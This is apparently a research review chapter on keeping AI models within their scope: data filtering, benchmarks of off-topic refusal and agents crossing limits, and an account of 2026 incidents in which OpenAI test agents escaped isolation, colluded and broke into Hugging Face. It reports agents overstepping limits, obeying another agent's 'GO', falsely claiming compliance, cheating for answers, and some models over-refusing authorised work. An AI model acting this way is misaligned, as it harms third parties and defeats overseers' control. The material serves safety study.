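Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed training a model on knowledge up to 1911 and seeing whether it could discover general relativity, which Einstein published in 1915. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article based on reporting in *Nature*, describes similar attempts. The researcher Michael Hla trained a model on text from before 1900 and gave it descriptions of experiments that had puzzled physicists of the time. It once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses,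 which is close to the idea of the photon, but it mostly failed and seemed to imitate the language of old physics without understanding it. In another experiment, a model analyzed many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's laws, and it produced a different, incorrect law of gravity for each one.

The talkie model did slightly better with computer programming, which its training text could not have covered if the filter worked. After seeing a few Python programs, it wrote some correct ones, all of them single lines or small changes to the examples. For instance, given a program that encodes a message by shifting letters forwards, it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues found that such models improve slowly but steadily at this task as they grow.

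Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that the failures have a structural cause. Language models can find patterns in plentiful data and are getting better at deducing conclusions from given premises. But general relativity required a new premise that the few available observations did not determine, and Zahavy considers language models incapable of coming up with one.

His paper appeared in January 2026. In May, an AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. 张 quotes the computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan, who led the planetary experiment, as calling this real conceptual progress because the AI introduced some small new abstractions, although it also drew on ideas already in the literature. The historical models are far smaller than the systems that do such work, so their failures are weak evidence about what a leading model could infer.

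Filtering could also fail without a leap like Einstein's. A model may be able to deduce a withheld step from textbooks that the developers kept, and Zahavy accepts that models are good at deduction. Facts that somebody had to measure are safer to withhold, because reasoning alone can't reveal the result of an unpredictable experiment. Dangerous knowledge in chemistry and biology is probably a mixture of deducible steps and measured facts. A strong drug-design model might infer even some of the measured facts, since it is supposed to predict experimental results well enough that its owners don't need to run the experiments.

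Rathi and Radford warn that the trend they measured might reverse in more capable models, which could learn a subject from the few examples that slip through a filter or that a search tool provides. They expect filtering to help even then, because a model must reason at length to work out an unfamiliar subject, and a monitor can read that reasoning. The Paris experiment is a reason for caution, since that model made the connection during training and left no written reasoning to monitor.

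## Telling a general model to stay within its scope

Filtering has to happen before training, so it is little help to a company that buys access to a finished general model. The company can instead tell the model what its job is, usually in a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation. The system prompt for a drug-design assistant might list the tasks to help with, the subjects to decline and what to say when declining.

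Telling a model to stay within its scope works only if the model recognises when something is out of scope and then doesn't do it. Tests on chatbots mostly measure whether the model recognises this, while tests on agents can also show what a model does when staying in scope means leaving a job unfinished.

### Off-topic questions to a chatbot

*OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 open-weight models in the roles of 21 assistants with narrow jobs, such as helping bank customers or scheduling medical appointments. The researchers wrote a system prompt for each assistant that set out what it should do and refuse, with examples of both.

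Every assistant received 50 questions within its job and 3,351 outside it, in each of three languages. The off-topic questions came from a standard multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, so the medical scheduler might have to decline a question about astronomy. A language model also reworded each off-topic question to look like the assistant's normal business without changing the information requested.

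The score combines A, the percentage of in-domain questions that the assistant accepts, with R, the average of its refusal rates for plain and reworded off-topic questions. It is their harmonic mean:

score = 2 × A × R / (A + R)

A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of two numbers, so an assistant that answers everything scores zero, and so does one that refuses everything. In English, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B accepted 99.32% of in-domain questions. It refused 80.42% of the plain off-topic questions and 35.82% of the reworded ones, which gives:

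R = (80.42 + 35.82) / 2 = 58.12

score = 2 × 99.32 × 58.12 / (99.32 + 58.12) = 73.33

An ordinary average of A and R would have been 78.72. In the main comparison of 12 models, English scores ranged from 23.84 for Llama-3.1 8B to 79.96 for Mistral 24B.

Lei and colleagues report that, on average, the 12 models they tested failed to refuse about 12% of plain off-topic questions and about 71% of reworded ones. The English results they list for those models average about 30% and 74%, so the 12% figure may be too low. In both sets of figures, rewording a question made a model much more likely to answer it.

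The off-topic questions were harmless, but Lei and colleagues argue that an assistant that answers them is out of its developer's control. That slightly overstates the problem, because developers separately train models to refuse dangerous requests. A banking assistant that answers a question about astronomy might still refuse to help make a poison. However, a domain restriction is also supposed to block dangers that nobody thought to list, and general safety training may not cover those.

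Better prompting helped some models a great deal. When the researchers followed each question with a reminder to focus on the system prompt, Llama-3.3 70B's score rose from 54 to 95, and it refused 85% of reworded questions instead of 4%. Asking the same model to restate the question in its simplest form before answering raised its score by 23 points. But with the reminder, Gemma-3 27B accepted only 37% of legitimate questions, down from 74%, and its score fell by about 13 points. In Hindi, Mistral 24B's acceptance rate fell from 67% to 19%. A company would need to test such a reminder on its own model, in every language its customers use.

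Accepting one out-of-scope question could also make a model more likely to accept others. In a test of the personnel assistant, the researchers first gave each model a reworded question that it was likely to accept, then continued the conversation. Mistral 24B's refusal rate for reworded questions fell from 93% to 29%, and Llama-3.3 70B's from 69% to 3%. A test that starts a new conversation for every question would miss this effect.

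### Newer models and mixed requests

These open-weight models are now dated, and the best closed models of 2025 did much better. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 both scored about 97. GPT-5 scored 89, mainly because it refused only 63% of the reworded questions. Lei and colleagues caution that a high score is not enough to call a model safe for its job. With further rewording, they got both GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 to answer a programming question outside the assistant's scope.

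Newer chatbots follow a single rule well but have trouble when a request involves several. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Policy*, tested nine models as chatbots for 30 invented companies. In one example, a customer with diabetes asks about lunch options. The company lets its chatbot describe products but not give personal medical advice, so the chatbot should answer part of the question and decline the rest.

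Five of the models also received matching questions that involved only one rule. They mishandled 2.4% to 4.2% of these, compared with 15.9% to 49.3% of the questions that involved several rules. They usually got one half right, either giving the permitted information or withholding the forbidden part. Liu and colleagues also put 90 questions to three chatbots that city governments were already using, and judged 44 of the answers wrong. They designed the questions to expose this weakness, so the public probably sees a lower error rate.

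A drug-design assistant would receive many requests that are only partly within its scope. A chemist might ask which of two molecules is less toxic and how much of the less toxic one a particular patient could safely take. If the company has excluded medical advice, the assistant should answer only the first part.

### Agents that cannot finish without leaving their scope

A chatbot that leaves its scope gives an answer it should have withheld, but an agent that does so may take an action nobody can undo. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that carry out penetration tests, in which a client authorises someone to try to break in to find security weaknesses. The contract limits what the tester may touch, and going further can be a crime.

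The researchers built 30 tasks in isolated test environments. In each task, the agent could reach its goal only by doing something the written scope prohibited, so an agent that obeyed had to stop without finishing.

Eight models attempted every task under two conditions, with the same environment and goal in both. In the first, the instructions said that no restrictions applied, so the share of completed runs measured capability. In the second, the instructions included the scope, and the share of runs in which the agent stayed within it measured scope adherence. Each model made 90 unrestricted runs and 180 restricted ones.

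Each task had a secret code that an agent could obtain only by going outside the scope. If an agent submitted the code in a restricted run, an automatic check recorded a violation. This check produces very few false alarms, but it misses agents that go outside the scope without finding the code, or that find the code and don't submit it.

A second model, Claude Sonnet 5, therefore judged every restricted run in which the check found no violation. It could search the full record of the agent's actions and had a list of what each task prohibited. To report a violation, it had to cite a specific action and the rule the action broke. It did not know which model it was judging.

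For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the check found violations in 32.2% of restricted runs, and the judge found them in 49.2% of the rest:

violation rate = 32.2% + (67.8% × 0.492) = 65.6%

scope adherence = 100% − 65.6% = 34.4%

Across all eight models, the check found 227 violations in 1,440 restricted runs and the judge found another 331, so the check alone would have missed more than half of them.

The judge was somewhat too strict. A human expert reviewed 100 of the runs it had judged, without seeing its verdicts. The expert found no violation that the judge had missed, but disagreed with 14 of the 50 it had reported. The last column below corrects for this.

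| Model | Capability | Scope adherence | Adherence, corrected for judge errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.1% | 70.0% | 77.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.1% | 34.4% | 38.1% |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 67.8% | 42.8% | 47.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54.4% | 55.0% | 60.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 54.4% | 65.0% | 71.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 44.4% | 60.6% | 66.9% |
| Trinity Large Thinking | 12.2% | 86.7% | 95.6% |
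| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 12.2% | 75.6% | 83.5% |

Caldwell and colleagues describe the violation rates as an upper bound because every task forced the agent to choose between its goal and its scope. Ordinary work often has a permitted way to finish, so violations should be less common there. This argument is reasonable but untested, because the benchmark included no tasks with a permitted solution. The tasks also resembled security competitions, and a model that suspected a test might have been more or less careful than usual. If the models were more careful, they could exceed their scope more often for a real client than they did in the benchmark.

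Dead ends also occur in real work. A drug-design agent would reach one whenever its permitted data and equipment were not enough to find a promising molecule.

More formal wording is unlikely to solve the problem. Caldwell and colleagues wrote each scope both as a casual message and as a formal document with numbered rules or headed lists. Overall violation rates for the two versions differed by only 0.4 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.8 violated the scope about 11 points more often when it was written casually, but 30 tasks are too few to show whether that difference is real.

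### When nobody has stated the limit

Some agents leave their scope because nobody told them what it was. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave three commercial coding agents 128 routine jobs, such as restarting services and deleting old files. In one job, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files but did not mention that some belonged to a colleague.

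The agents proposed 143 out-of-scope actions. In 132 of these cases, neither the request nor any tool output the agent had read stated the rule the action would break. The researchers then added a statement of scope to every request and reran all the jobs. In 384 runs, no agent proposed an out-of-scope action.

These jobs had a permitted solution, unlike the *ScopeBench* tasks. This difference supports Caldwell and colleagues' view that their violation rates are unusually high, although the two studies also used different models and kinds of work. But the researchers derived their scope statements from the benchmark's answer key, so they were complete. A laboratory has no answer key for drug discovery, so its instructions would leave some cases undecided.

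In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment in reverse by removing the scope statement. In 76 tasks, the coding agent Claude Code, running the model GLM-4.6, never overstepped when the request stated its scope, but overstepped in 17.1% of runs without the statement. In a larger set of tasks that also varied in other ways, removing the statement raised the rate by only 2.6 percentage points.

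The software around the model also had a large effect. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code but in only 1.1% in OpenHands, which asks the user before continuing. A company therefore cannot assume that a model that stays within its scope in one product will do so in another.

### Knowing the limit and crossing it anyway

Clearer instructions may solve the problem if an agent misunderstands its limits, but they are much less likely to help if it understands the limits and breaks them to finish the job. *ScopeBench* cannot always distinguish these cases because its judge assesses only what an agent did, not why.

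*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang et al., 2026) provides more direct evidence. It tested 12 open-weight models on office work in invented organisations. As in *ScopeBench*, an agent could not finish without breaking a rule. For example, it might have to make a payment that needed two signatures when only one person had signed. Lee and colleagues note that impossible tasks also contributed to a real incident at OpenAI in 2026.

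The rule appeared either in the user's instructions or in an internal document that the task pointed to. In some runs, the software also pushed the agent to persist, by telling it to see the job through and sending it back to work when it stopped too early. The average violation rates were:

| Where the rule appeared | Without pressure to persist | With pressure to persist |
|---|---|---|
| In the user's instructions | 4.7% | 8.5% |
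| In an internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

Agents that broke a document's rule under pressure had usually seen the rule. In 98.3% of these cases, it had appeared in the text they received before they first used a work tool. A judge model examined 98 of the violations and found that in 87 of them, the agent had written the rule down in its reasoning before acting. All 98 came from tasks on which the agent's model had complied when the software did not push it to persist. The agents' most common justification was that the user wanted the job done.

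These agents had clearly noticed the rule, but they may have wrongly assumed that the user's request outranked an office document, since they followed the same rule far more often when it came from the user. A company could reduce this risk by putting its most important limits in the instructions rather than in manuals. But pressure to persist nearly doubled the violation rate even when the rule was in the instructions.

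Performance targets may create similar pressure. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tests agents that understand a constraint but break it to improve a performance measure. A drug company might create the same conflict by judging its agent on how many promising molecules it finds each month.

Sometimes an agent recognises the limit only after crossing it. In 46 of the *ScopeBench* violations, the agent obtained the secret code but never submitted it. Caldwell and colleagues saw agents realise that they had left their scope and then look for a permitted solution until they ran out of turns. Turning back is better than using the forbidden result, but the action may already have damaged a client's system.

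Companies cannot rely on agents to report their own violations. In the sample that the judge model examined, Gemma 4 26B falsely claimed compliance in 12 of 20 cases. Other models did so less often, and Qwen 3.8 27B never did in its 10 cases.

An agent can also lose track of a limit it followed earlier. A model can take in only so much text at once, so during a long job the software may replace earlier messages with a summary. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) reports a loss-of-control rate of 0% when the summary kept the agent's constraints and 87% when it left them out. Restoring the missing constraint prevented the violation in the same task.

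Such omissions are easy to make because a progress summary naturally covers what the agent has done and what remains. A drug-design agent might therefore stay in scope during a short test but leave it during a weeks-long project, even if nobody has changed the model or its original instructions. Software could reduce this risk by repeating the original limits after every summary.

### Whether more capable models stay in scope

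*ScopeBench* reports mixed results on whether more capable models adhere better to their scope. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 10 percentage points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability and 35.6 points higher on scope adherence. But the two least capable models had the highest adherence. They may often have failed before getting far enough to break the scope, so their high adherence doesn't necessarily show that they respected it. The other six models show no clear relationship between capability and adherence.

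The pattern is somewhat clearer for chatbots. In *OffTopicEval*, each closed-model developer's leading model scored at least 12 points higher than its smaller model. The open-weight Qwen-3 models were less consistent. The two smallest scored 17 and 31 in English, but the 8-billion-parameter model scored slightly higher than the 235-billion-parameter one (79.3 against 77.8).

Step-by-step reasoning had mixed effects as well. It raised the refusal rate for reworded questions from 24% to 93% in the 30-billion-parameter version, but lowered it from 17% to 4% in the 32-billion-parameter version. Reasoning may help a model recognize a disguised question, or help it justify answering one.

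Larger models were not always more restrained in *Unfinished-Bench* either. GPT-OSS 120B broke 89.7% of document rules when the software pushed it to persist. Without that pressure, it broke 64.9%, while six other models, including the much smaller Qwen 3.8 27B, broke no more than 6.2%. A model probably needs some basic competence to recognise a limit, but beyond that, its developer's training choices may matter more than its size.

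A model may also stay in scope by refusing too much. *AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models and agent systems on pairs of related tasks. One task in each pair looked risky but was authorised, and the other looked routine but required an unauthorised action. GPT-5.5 avoided unsafe actions in 99.5% of the unauthorised tasks but completed only 28.7% of the authorised ones. Kimi K3 was just as safe and completed 58.7%, so at least some of GPT-5.5's refusals were unnecessary. Larger models were not consistently better at telling the two kinds of task apart.

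This is a particular problem in drug design, where legitimate work often looks dangerous. An assistant that refuses to discuss toxicity is little help to a chemist trying to make a medicine safer, and a company might replace it with a less restrictive model. *AgentBoundary* gives an idea of the trade-off. A modified version of Qwen3.8 27B, described as "uncensored", completed 90.2% of the authorised tasks, compared with 37.1% for the original. But its safety rate on the unauthorised tasks was only 66.4%, compared with 97.4% for the original.

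## The 2026 OpenAI incidents: what was assumed about isolation and monitoring

The agents in *ScopeBench* worked in closed test environments, so they harmed nobody when they left their scope. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their environment, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given them a narrow task and restricted their network access, and it already had monitoring software that could have raised an alarm.

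Most of what the public knows about the incident comes from OpenAI. OpenAI (2026) first disclosed its part in it on 21 July. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) gave a fuller account on 26 August, after an investigation whose findings the company checked with outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike. Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, independently investigated the models' behaviour.

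### From a security test to a break-in

The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. In each task, an agent has to break a program to obtain a hidden answer, or "flag". OpenAI wanted to know the most its models could do, so it ran them with a reduced tendency to refuse such work and without the filters that stop customers from using them for attacks. An unreleased research model was responsible for most of what followed, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

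Agents that could not solve their tasks looked for the answers elsewhere and inferred that Hugging Face might have them. They ran their own code on 41 of its production servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also got into individual accounts on four other services, where OpenAI found no sign of wider damage.

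The trouble had begun two months earlier, while OpenAI was still training the research model:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file |
| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet without permission |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices an agent exchanging messages and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 4–5 July | The agents' heavy activity knocks out a shared internal service, and OpenAI opens a security incident |
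| 8 July | OpenAI has rebuilt the service, and agents get back onto the internet |
| 11–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 19 July | A security alert prompts OpenAI to investigate |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

Hugging Face found and stopped the intrusion on its own systems before OpenAI connected it to the test. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the agents took tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend. The immediate consequences were limited, but *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) notes that similar behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse.

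### An isolated environment with one connection

OpenAI called the test environment "highly isolated". The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software packages through an internal service that had access. This resembles Lampson's relaxed rule, under which a confined program may call another program that the customer trusts. The agents' confinement was therefore no more secure than that service.

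OpenAI had some reason to trust the environment. The company had tested and validated it, and the agents got out by combining flaws that were unknown at the time. But testing could show only that the testers had found no way out, and the agents put far more effort into looking for one. OpenAI reports that the agents used an "incredibly large amount of reasoning effort".

Critics think people could have seen the weakness without knowing about any particular flaw. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety contractor at OpenAI, told Booth that an environment connected to a package service was never truly sealed. She has audited systems of the kind used in nuclear power plants, which often have no physical connection to the internet. Jason Keirstead, a security executive, told The Stack, a technology publication, that the agents' access to the service was "entirely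 unnecessary". OpenAI had allowed it so that models could install software that some tasks required. Adding a connection to an isolated system usually makes it more useful but also means its operators must trust another component.

OpenAI's repair in early July relied on the original assumption. The security team blocked a route it knew about, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, and the company then restarted its security tests. The team had not established that there were no other gaps, and by 8 July agents were back on the internet through a different weakness. The team's leaders also did not know that agents had been using the service to exchange messages, so the repair addressed only part of the problem.

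OpenAI had also relied on isolating the agents from one another, and most were supposed to work alone. Once they could leave messages for one another, they could use weaknesses that other agents had found and continue from where others had stopped. A safety test that measured what a single agent could do would have underestimated what the group could do.

Bengio and colleagues had singled out copies of one system as especially likely to collude, and most of these agents were copies of one research model. Drexler had hoped that an honest critic could stop a collusive scheme. Some agents did refuse to take part, calling the activity unethical, and a few took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data, but the intrusion continued because it did not need every agent's cooperation. OpenAI believes the unauthorised messages grew out of training on other tasks, in which it had allowed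 agents to work together. If so, a skill that was harmless in its intended setting spread to one where the developers had forbidden it.

### A narrow task and a wide search

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* points out that nobody instructed the agents to attack Hugging Face. In its first disclosure, OpenAI described them as "going to extreme lengths to achieve a rather narrow testing goal". The goal stayed narrow throughout. It specified what counted as success but did not effectively limit what the agents would do to achieve it.

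Impossible or nearly impossible tasks made this worse. Before the incident, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. Agents could stop once they solved a task, but they rarely gave up on unsolvable ones, and some tried increasingly risky approaches as they spent more effort. *Unfinished-Bench* later found the same weakness in office work, where pressure to persist made agents break more rules.

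The incident also exposes a gap in Drexler's argument that optimisation discourages a service from using resources on anything irrelevant to its job. Breaking into another company takes a lot of computation, but it appeared relevant to these agents. Most of them already had the correct flag, obtained by cheating, but they had read online that the test also checked whether an agent had used the intended method, so they kept working on Hugging Face for days. This gained them nothing, because OpenAI's own version of the test did not include that check.

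Training had probably encouraged this behaviour. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the research model and found that agents had increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools. The training process then reinforced that behaviour. A developer may therefore give a narrow task to a model that has learned in training to look beyond the task.

Some agents recognised the limit. One paused after writing in its reasoning that the user had asked for an attack on the test target, not on an outside company. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued. The earlier experiments on scope adherence tested whether agents obey their operators' limits, but this agent also accepted permission from a source that had no authority to give it.

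In *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026), the technology writer Glyn Moody argues that calling such agents "rogue" is an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures important issues. The objection is fair here, because the word draws attention away from choices people made, such as setting tasks no model had solved and rewarding only the answer.

The models, however, were general ones with strong hacking skills, and OpenAI had deliberately reduced their refusals for a test of hacking. A theorem prover that knew nothing about computer networks might have just as much reason to look for answers elsewhere when it got stuck, but it would lack the skills to reach them. The incident is strong evidence against relying on a narrow task to contain a general model, but it does not show how well a lack of knowledge would contain a model. A drug-design assistant built on a general model would be closer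 to OpenAI's agents than to the theorem prover, although most of its work would give it less practice at breaking into computer systems.

### Safeguards left off during the test

OpenAI had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. OpenAI used them on many of its leading training runs and on a large majority of its staff's work with coding agents, but not on these tests. It later estimated that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

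That estimate may be somewhat generous because it concerns the monitors OpenAI was using by late August, and during the investigation the company had improved its monitoring methods on exactly the kinds of behaviour involved. But many of the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, so even a less well-tuned monitor would have had plenty of evidence to detect.

OpenAI says it left off the filters that block attacks because they would have prevented it from measuring the models' full ability. That reason doesn't explain the missing monitors, since software that only reads an agent's reasoning and alerts a person need not affect the score. An unnamed OpenAI employee told Booth that tests ran on a separate system that the company did not monitor by default. If so, these tests could have gone unmonitored without anyone deciding that was safe.

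Another possible explanation is that OpenAI underestimated its models, though it does not give this reason in either of its accounts. The Stack cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI was warned, after models escaped their environments in earlier tests, that its training approach could lead to a breakaway hacking incident. If the report is right, the main problem was that OpenAI did not act on the warnings.

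Likewise, in late May, people at OpenAI saw an agent exchanging messages and found cases of forbidden internet access, but those responsible for the July repair did not learn what the messages meant. A monitor would have helped only if its alerts had reached someone with the authority to stop the tests. OpenAI acknowledges that it should have responded faster to some of the early signals.

Axios reports that the agents could also read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's internal systems, including credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool. The alert on 19 July shows that OpenAI's security monitoring was still working. But an operator who counts isolation and monitoring as separate safeguards has to consider whether a system that defeats isolation can then interfere with monitoring.

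Ordinary product safeguards might have made a large difference. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. The rate could be more than 100 times lower when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. This is encouraging for products, but developers often remove such safeguards to find out what a new model can do, which is when they know least about it.

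### The September breach

In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the change of pace to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that the company's forthcoming Astra model might reach its "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. OpenAI had resumed some work under stricter rules when another agent escaped on 20 September.

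This agent was training on a search task. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that it was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web, but a gap in the network restrictions let it reach a public chatbot service on the live internet. The training process already penalised such escapes, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报. OpenAI considered the breach less serious than the earlier incidents.

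Monitoring worked much better this time. An alarm went off within 15 minutes and reached human reviewers three minutes later. In July, eight days had passed between the agents' first break-in at Hugging Face and the alert that led OpenAI to them. But according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the kill switch failed, although OpenAI did stop the training run.

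"Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet," OpenAI said in its report, quoted by IANS. The company had also assumed that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The model did reach the internet, and monitoring detected it. The written safety case did not prevent the breach, but it showed which part of the argument had failed and why the other training runs could not simply continue. Clymer and colleagues want auditors to withdraw a system's certification in such circumstances, but in this case OpenAI withdrew its own approval.

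OpenAI at first stopped only the affected run. 北京商报 reports that it then decided to pause all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and tested the system further, and announced this wider pause on 25 September. The company decided not to restart the affected run and planned to begin a new one with more training against such behaviour.

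### Offline training, faster halts and safety cases

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, divides the company's safeguards among three stages: research, use by its own staff, and public release. Frontier training now runs without live internet access. If a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, training stops automatically, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026). The automatic stop matters because the September agent was not supposed to have live access either.

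OpenAI also used its strongest models to attack its new defences. *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that they found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between isolated tasks. It is far better to find these weaknesses in a deliberate exercise than through a break-in, but they show that gaps remained even after a company with strong reasons to be careful had improved its security.

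OpenAI no longer relies on isolation alone. It now monitors all internal uses of its models that involve tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). Since August, OpenAI's rules for the most severe alerts have required staff to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, the reverse of what happened in May.

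OpenAI uses a system called Control Room to stop its models. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system connects every research job that runs a model and halts the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Output also halts if Control Room goes down, so models should not keep running when the system can't stop them.

The 35 seconds start only when a person or program triggers the halt. In September the alert took up to 18 minutes to reach a person, about 30 times as long as the halt itself should now take. A faster switch therefore helps most when a monitor can trigger it automatically, which OpenAI describes as its eventual aim for severe problems, but it doesn't help with a breach that no monitor detects.

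Safety cases are the least developed of the changes. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability can bring unexpected behaviour. A case written for one model may rest on assumptions that do not hold for its successor.

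Monitoring takes about a fifth of the computing power involved, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, and OpenAI says that the wider response has delayed its research. Alspach (2026) reports in *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* that security experts thought tests of the most capable models might need complete physical separation from outside networks. The OpenAI employee who spoke to Booth, however, said that "it's impossible to patch every single thing that a creative AI can do". Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a non-profit group, favours stronger containment but wants people to prepare for even the best practices to fall short.

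OpenAI calls the July incident a "warning shot" and expects other models, including freely available ones, to reach similar abilities soon. Its response combines isolation with monitoring and with training that rewards a model for stopping when a task is broken or impossible. This training addresses the reason the agents looked for a way out, which a stronger barrier would not have done.

### Incidents elsewhere and what developers must disclose

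The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes agents that took sustained action against real people during a hacking test. AISI had given the agents internet access to imitate the tools of a real attacker, so they did not have to get past a barrier. It had relied on them to stay within their task, but in a small number of runs they did not. AISI paused its riskiest tests, then tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and reconsidered how it designs the tests. It calls the incident one of several across the sector.

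Nobody outside these organisations can be sure how many such events there have been. According to Booth, California and New York have passed laws that require large developers to report critical safety incidents only if they risk more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Those laws did not require the Hugging Face break-in to be reported. Moody writes that OpenAI also seems to have known for months, without disclosing it, that its agents had taken over an old German-language wiki to exchange messages. The lack of a public record of a breach therefore gives customers and regulators little reason to conclude that a developer's containment has held.

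## Random hardware faults in AI systems

OpenAI's agents escaped by searching for weaknesses, but a system might also leave its limits because of a hardware fault. Yampolskiy (2015), in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, imagined a system whose friendliness depends on one stored bit, a 0 or 1. Manufacturing defects and cosmic rays occasionally flip bits, and flipping that one would make the system unfriendly. He considered this highly unlikely, but argued that designers should address it because the probability is not zero.

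A language model's good behaviour comes from billions of weights, not one bit. In a model with 27 billion 16-bit weights, a random flip has a 1 in 432 billion chance of hitting any particular bit. If only one bit mattered and faults struck at random, hitting that bit would take about 8 billion years on average at one flip a week. Measurements made since 2015 cast doubt on both assumptions.

### Bit flips and silent errors

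The effect of a flip depends on which bit changes. Many AI models store each weight in a 16-bit format that works like scientific notation. One bit gives the sign, eight give the exponent (a power of two) and seven give the remaining digits. A weight of 0.015625, for example, could change in these ways:

| Bit that flips | New value |
|---|---|
| Last digit | 0.015747 |
| Sign | −0.015625 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 0.0078125 |
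| Highest exponent bit | About 5.3 × 10^36 |

*TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule for the exponent. If its bits are numbered from 0 to 7, flipping bit j multiplies the value by 2^(2^j) if the bit was a 0 and divides it by the same amount if the bit was a 1. Most weights are well below 1 in size, so their highest exponent bit is a 0, and flipping it produces an enormous number.

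Computers guard against bit flips with error-correcting codes (ECC), which store a few extra bits alongside the data. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) explains that the most common kind of ECC can correct one wrong bit and detect two. This kind is ineffective against three or more, and it cannot help when a chip reads the right numbers from memory but adds or multiplies them incorrectly. Google gives the example of a processor that calculates 1 + 1 = 3.

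Silent data corruption occurs when hardware produces a wrong result without signalling an error. Lampson wrote that a program that computes wrongly at least leaves wrong answers as evidence, but somebody still has to recognise them as wrong. That is much harder with one of the billions of intermediate results inside a language model than with 1 + 1 = 3, because nobody knows the right value in advance.

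### How often it happens

The best data come from training, when companies run thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computation, for weeks or months. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on a model it trained on about 16,000 GPUs, lists 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Meta attributed six to silent data corruption, or one every nine days. According to *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), by Ma, Pei and colleagues, Google estimated at about the same time that silent data corruption occurred every week or two while it trained its Gemini models.

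More recent figures come from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. In July 2026, Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, reported on a detection system that had watched the company's training jobs for 35 million GPU-hours. It found 18 incidents and traced them to 13 faulty GPUs. For a cluster of 10,000 GPUs, that works out as

35,000,000 / 18 / 10,000 ≈ 194 hours

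or one incident about every eight days.

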